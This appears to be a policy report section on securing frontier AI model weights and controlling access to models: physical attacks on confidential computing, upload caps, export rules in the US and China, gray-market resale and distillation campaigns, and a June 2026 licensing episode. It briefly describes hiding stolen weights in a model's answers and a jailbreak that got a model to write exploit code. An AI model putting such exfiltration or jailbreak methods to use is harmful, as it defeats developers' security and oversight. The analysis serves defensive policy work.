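In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory modules, could extract the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. It could also recover other secret keys from the protected memory of AMD machines. An attacker with the attestation keys could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's chips. The chipmakers generally don't claim that their designs stop physical attacks like this. That is reasonable when a cloud company is guarding its own building, but a dishonest partner has the machine, the tools and plenty of time. Seals, cameras and the developer's own staff on site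 would make such an attack riskier for the partner.

### Limiting what can leave

A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research therefore proposed capping how much data can leave the data centre.

Suppose a partner's site produces a billion words of answers a day, or about 6 gigabytes of text, and the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 days to send a terabyte of weights, and customers would notice the loss of service long before then. A thief who could avoid notice by using only 5% of the allowance would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The cap has to be on equipment that the partner cannot reconfigure, and it does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

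A thief who controls the server could also hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers by subtly changing their wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to catch this by recalculating answers on a trusted machine and looking for words the model was unlikely to choose. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check slowed the theft more than 200-fold.

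Staff controls deal with people who have legitimate access. Developers can keep that group small, require two people to approve any copying and log every use of a key. These controls can miss simple tricks. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets, had pasted material from company files into a notes application and converted it to PDFs before uploading it. Weights are far too large to steal that way, but an administrator who can change the logging could copy them by other means and hide the evidence.

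### How secure is secure enough?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is the usual standard for judging how well a developer protects its weights. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
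| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by the most capable states' cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND recommends keeping weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access and using confidential computing. It judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would need government help to reach it.

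Developers' later statements suggest they were aiming lower. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, but its policy did not promise to stop state programmes aimed specifically at the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended security levels between SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model could do. These were goals the companies set for themselves, and security may have improved since.

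Thieves can choose where to attack, so a developer that has SL4 protection at home but keeps a copy of a model at a foreign partner's SL2 site has, in practice, SL2 protection for that model. The partner also controls much of what defines SL4 at its site, such as staff screening and control of the building.

### What the three defences can do

End-use checks lose most of their value for leaked model weights. Inspectors can confirm that the machines run approved software, the seals are intact and the logs contain no odd transfers. They might find an unauthorised copy if they looked at the right disk. But they cannot prove that no copy exists, because one could be on any disk in any country. The Swiss government could not find every copy of the Tinners' nuclear designs even in its own archives.

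Licence conditions are more useful because they can apply before the developer sends the file. They could specify which machines may hold the weights, who keeps the key, how much data may leave each day and how quickly the partner must report a breach. The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already asks developers of the most capable models to keep a register of all stored copies and to protect unreleased weights with confidential computing. A licence could make similar terms binding on a foreign host.

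Some conditions also allow approval to be withdrawn after delivery. If the machine needs a new key every week, the developer can stop the authorised copy by withholding the next one, whereas revoking a chip licence leaves the chips running. If the machine has no internet connection, somebody would have to bring each key in person. Withholding a key does not affect a copy that a thief has already decrypted.

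Vetting should work better for weights than for chips. A developer may have only a few foreign hosts, so it can spend months investigating each one. It also has more to lose than a chip distributor, because the stolen weights are its own product, while a distributor gets paid even if the server is diverted. Still, a developer eager for foreign revenue may accept a risk whose worst effects would fall on other people.

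A developer that vets a company thoroughly still learns little about a technician the company hires next year, or about what the host government might order its staff to do. The developer can reduce its dependence on the partner by using its own employees for the most sensitive jobs. Where it cannot do that, it can avoid the problem by keeping the weights in its home country and sending only the model's answers abroad, though the customer then gets slower replies and has to let its data leave the country.

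### The American control that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first general US control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 32,000 H100s 90 days under the earlier assumptions. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* gives the control's classification number as 4E091.

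According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule did not control open weights or the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open model. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could export closed weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo, but weights stored abroad were subject to strict security conditions. An American developer could therefore use many foreign hosts, provided that it protected the weights.

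The second exemption would have weakened the control as open models improved. If a Chinese developer published an open model stronger than an American competitor's closed model, the closed model's weights would no longer need a licence, however much computing had gone into them. This is logical, since a barred user could download the better model.

The rule also covered weights that a customer might create on rented chips. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed some cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an unauthorised export of the trained model. A cloud company could therefore break the rule without sending the weights itself.

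According to GAO, most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, and some provisions had a deadline of January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the rule just before the first deadline and confirmed in November 2026 that it had never enforced it.

There is now no general licence requirement aimed at frontier weights. BIS can still influence where they go because a foreign host needs advanced chips to run them. Where those chips need a licence, BIS could attach security conditions for the weights.

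Under BIS's *Part 734*, sending unclassified software or technology abroad does not count as an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption and the sender does not intentionally store it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. But knowingly giving someone the means to decrypt controlled technology requires the same permission as exporting it. This is a sensible test for weights, because a partner that holds an encrypted file without the key cannot run the model.

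The Commerce Department has also acted without a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an is-informed letter of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered releases to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also covered access to the models, which raises different questions from possession of the weights.

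The controls did not last long. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that Commerce was lifting them and that users would regain access. A letter imposing such controls binds only the company that receives it, so another developer could have sent the weights of an equally capable model to a foreign partner that same week.

### China's Announcement No. 48

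China is considering a broader control on its own developers. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as an attempt to limit transfers of tools that Beijing regards as vital to national security and its competition with Washington.

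According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would also need a licence, and the draft would ban exports of models trained on the more sensitive "core data".

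The parameter and ranking tests would catch some models that the American threshold missed. But a model's rank can change after a developer installs it abroad. For example, a model in eleventh place could rise to tenth when a competitor withdrew. Rankings also differ from one benchmark to another.

How the draft would treat a sale depends largely on where the weights are stored. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

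| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API (a connection for other software), an app or a website | Outside the control |
| Installs it on its own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Installs it in a foreign partner's or customer's data centre | An export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights | An automatic licence may be available |

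The third row matters most for a closed model. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so Baidu would need permission to install it in a Malaysian customer's data centre. Treating a company's own cloud more leniently makes sense because the developer keeps control of the machines, although the host country could still seize them.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) since the day of the announcement, even for exports already under way. They must register when they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under the control of a foreign owner. On the form, they state the recipient, the country, the technology's intended use and the expected value.

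The ownership requirement addresses transfers that happen through a change of ownership, without anyone having to move a file. Manus, a company that developed its AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and 荣 thinks the case helped to produce the new controls. Unlike a thief, the buyer in such a deal gets the engineers who can improve the weights as well as the weights themselves.

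Registration has not been a serious obstacle so far. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The account has an interest in making the policy look mild. Registration only tells the ministry about a transfer, whereas the final rule would let the ministry refuse one.

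### Open weights

A foreign partner cannot leak the weights of many of China's best models, because their developers already publish them. Anyone can download the complete weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The draft excludes technology that is already public, and 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open releases could get automatic licences.

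Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Export controls can still restrict the chips people need to run an open model on a large scale.

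## How do resellers pass on access to models, and can it be licensed?

Closed models, unlike open ones, are available only as a service, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer theirs in mainland China. A Chinese developer can still buy access to Anthropic's Claude through a reseller, and with enough of Claude's answers it can train its own model.

### The resale chain

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises research by ChinaTalk, describes a trade split among specialists. Account farms open accounts in bulk, other suppliers provide phone numbers that pass the sign-up checks, and identity brokers create false credentials. A proxy service, also known as a transfer station, sends the customer's request through one of these accounts and returns the answer. The American developer sees what looks like an ordinary customer, perhaps in Singapore.

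The jobs are much the same as in chip smuggling, but the prices are very different.

| | Smuggled chips | Resold access |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the product from its maker | A distributor or reseller | An account farm |
| Who hides the real customer | A front company, often with a nominee owner | An identity broker |
| Who passes the product on | A freight forwarder, over days or weeks | A proxy service, in seconds |
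| How the network recovers from a ban | It registers another company | It opens another account |
| What the final user pays | Perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price | As little as 10% of the developer's price |

A ban on access may not make Claude more expensive for Chinese buyers, because resellers can pool free trial credits, buy unused quotas, exploit student discounts, share one subscription among many users or pay with stolen cards. The developer or the cardholder bears much of the cost. Export controls do make smuggled chips more expensive, because smugglers have to buy each chip and charge extra for the risk.

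Some of the discount comes from cheating the customer. Researchers at CISPA, a German security laboratory, tested a proxy service that claimed to offer Google's Gemini 2.5. The service answered 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 bought from Google answered about 84% correctly, so the proxy was probably using a cheaper model. Proxy services also sell logs of their customers' requests and the models' answers as training data. A laboratory that buys the logs never contacts the American developer, so the developer has no account to ban. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and its prices are best read as examples.

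Legitimate companies also stand between users and developers. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), services such as OpenRouter give software companies a single connection to many models, which helps them compare prices and cope with outages. A distiller can use the same services to put another layer between itself and the developer.

### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures. In February 2026, the company accused three Chinese developers of breaching its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

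| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that avoid censored topics | Metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
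| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Technical clues, and timing that matched its product plans |

Dividing the totals shows why a limit on each account would have achieved little:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account

Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but if they lasted a month, the average account would have made about 22 exchanges a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. If Anthropic had capped every account at half the average, the laboratories could have got the same data by doubling the number of accounts, while many honest customers would have hit the cap. However, Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, so a cap might have caught some of those.

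One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Patterns across accounts were better evidence than individual requests. A request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is normal, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts are not. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods.

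CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. CNAS argues that even a third of this is orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to refine its R1 model. A third would actually be about 8 to 21 times as much. The three companies also did not take equal shares. If every exchange had the average length implied by Lambert's estimate, MiniMax's would contain at least 120 billion tokens, but DeepSeek's only about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion, less than the R1 set. The comparison is therefore better evidence of a large effect at MiniMax than at DeepSeek, although Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

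The data was probably cheap. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, or $400,000 from a reseller offering a 90% discount. Smuggled servers for one medium-sized computing cluster can cost over a hundred times that.

### The government's accusations and the replies

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not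 merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

The agencies also criticized the widely reported figure of $5.6 million for training DeepSeek's V3, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The objection is reasonable, but some of their evidence could apply only to later versions, because several of the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, did not exist until 2025, after V3 had come out.

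The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang rejected the accusations and called them an intentional attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. PC Gamer reported that the embassy called a similar accusation made by the White House in April "pure slander".

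Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that major AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and that academics distil other companies' models for research. Some critics called Anthropic hypocritical because AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission. That is a fair reason to have less sympathy for Anthropic, but it has no bearing on whether the laboratories used false accounts.

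### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The company has a commercial interest in that explanation, and nobody has measured how much this extraction contributed.

CNAS infers from the companies' effort that distillation works, since firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to put so much work into something useless. It adds that Chinese engineers have spoken of relying on distillation, and that China has fewer specialist firms selling expert-written training data. Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved some publicly available models on particular tests. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it does not show how much.

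To measure how much distillation helped a Chinese model, researchers would have to train the model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores cannot settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than in abstract puzzles, which could be because their developers copied answers about coding or because they decided that coding was more useful.

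Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has suggested that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If so, a developer that depends on distillation would need fresh answers from each new American model. Consistent with this, when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

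Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a laboratory still needs advanced chips to use the answers it collects at scale. CNAS stresses that American servers produce those answers, which frees the laboratory's own chips for other jobs. Both are right about different stages, so distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips but cannot replace the chips entirely.

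### Developers' defences

Anthropic bans customers by ownership as well as location. In September 2025 it extended its ban to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it does not serve, which includes Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The test resembles the BIS ownership rule that the government has suspended, but a private company can apply it without waiting for a trade truce to end. The ban should stop a Chinese company that signs up through an office in Singapore that it openly owns, but it does little against an account farm, because a false individual account has no corporate owner to look up.

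Anthropic says it has strengthened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Stronger checks make it harder to invent a customer, but a broker may still be able to pay a real person to pass them.

The best public evidence of success comes from pattern detection. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But by then MiniMax had completed some or most of its 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic could not take back the answers.

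No developer can see a distiller's whole pattern of requests on its own. CNAS gives the example of a distiller that sends requests to the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so each company sees only some of them. Amazon promises customers who use Claude on its Bedrock service that it won't share their requests or Claude's answers with model developers. Amazon also has less reason than Anthropic to look for distillers, because it earns money from many developers' models, and the big cloud platforms also offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

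Anthropic says it shares technical warning signs with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. The three security agencies want much more sharing of this kind, but SecureWorld notes that they did not say who should organise it or how the law would protect companies that took part. Sharing payment details and network addresses would probably be easier than sharing prompts, which may contain customers' secrets.

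The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A distiller that knows it has lost an account will open another, but it may train its model on the worse answers if it doesn't notice them. This could also harm honest customers. If a developer wrongly suspected 0.1% of 10 million honest customers, 10,000 people would be paying for worse answers with no way to find out.

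There is little evidence that these defences have reduced distillation overall. The agencies allege that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, even though Anthropic released Fable 5 more than three months after announcing its new measures. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign against Claude so far, according to The Next Web. No developer appears to have published figures from before and after a change in its defences. The resale price of access would be a useful substitute, since resellers should charge more if they have to replace accounts more often.

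### The June 2026 licensing experiment

Until June 2026, reselling Claude mainly violated Anthropic's terms of service, and any applicable fraud laws. The Commerce Department then briefly required an export licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models. It was concerned about hacking rather than resale or distillation, but this was the first real test of licensing access to a model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the main dates.

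1. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.
2. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received Commerce's is-informed letter. The licence requirement covered foreign nationals even inside the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer, a law firm. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.
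3. On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, put the number of institutions at more than 100. Fable 5 stayed offline.
4. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

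The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other researchers could repeat the test. If Anthropic is right, shutting down Fable 5 took very little away from attackers.

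The two sides settled the matter by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without a public order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the government's request.

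The shutdown showed that a developer can withdraw access to its models in an evening, far faster than any government could recall every exported chip. But Anthropic could not separate the users who worried the Commerce Department from everyone else, so Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, also lost access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

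A list of approved users can work for 100 institutions that officials already know, but it would be much harder to run for the general public. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality, which would let it apply a narrower order to honest customers. But an identity broker could respond by selling American identities.

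Licensing would do little by itself to stop resellers, because they already lie to open accounts. But it could make reselling riskier, because prosecutors could charge resellers within their reach with an export offence as well as fraud. It would also give cloud companies a legal reason to look for resale on their platforms, which they now have little commercial reason to do.

### Is using a model an export?

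Licensing this access depends on whether the government can treat the use of a model as an export. When someone in Canada sends a question to Claude, the weights stay on the server and only an answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown notes that under BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing, remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still has them on its website.

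Commerce cited two powers in its letter to Anthropic. The first lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for using the second power. How a risk concerning Chinese or Russian intelligence could justify a licence requirement for every Canadian is much less clear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce normally uses such letters to restrict sales to specific buyers.

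It is also unclear what item the letter controlled. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule covered model weights, whereas the letter covered the models and access to them. Export law defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not identify that item. The Remote Access Security Act further weakens Commerce's position, since Congress would hardly need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it.

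Commerce would have a stronger case if it focused on the models' answers. If a model gave a foreign user controlled technical information, that information would cross the border whether a person or a machine had written it. Mayer Brown suggests that officials may have been trying to control dangerous outputs rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. But that argument would more easily support requiring a licence for particular kinds of answer than banning all use.

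On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who had lost access to Fable 5, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that no existing export classification covered access to models in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*) and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 export-control law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic did not join the case.

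Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms. The court therefore never ruled on whether the letter was lawful, and Commerce could send a similar one to another developer. BIS avoided the question in its November rule on data centres by controlling the chips instead.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a category it keeps for newly restricted technologies, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models were likely to need a licence. BIS would still have to establish that it can control access to a model as well as its transfer.
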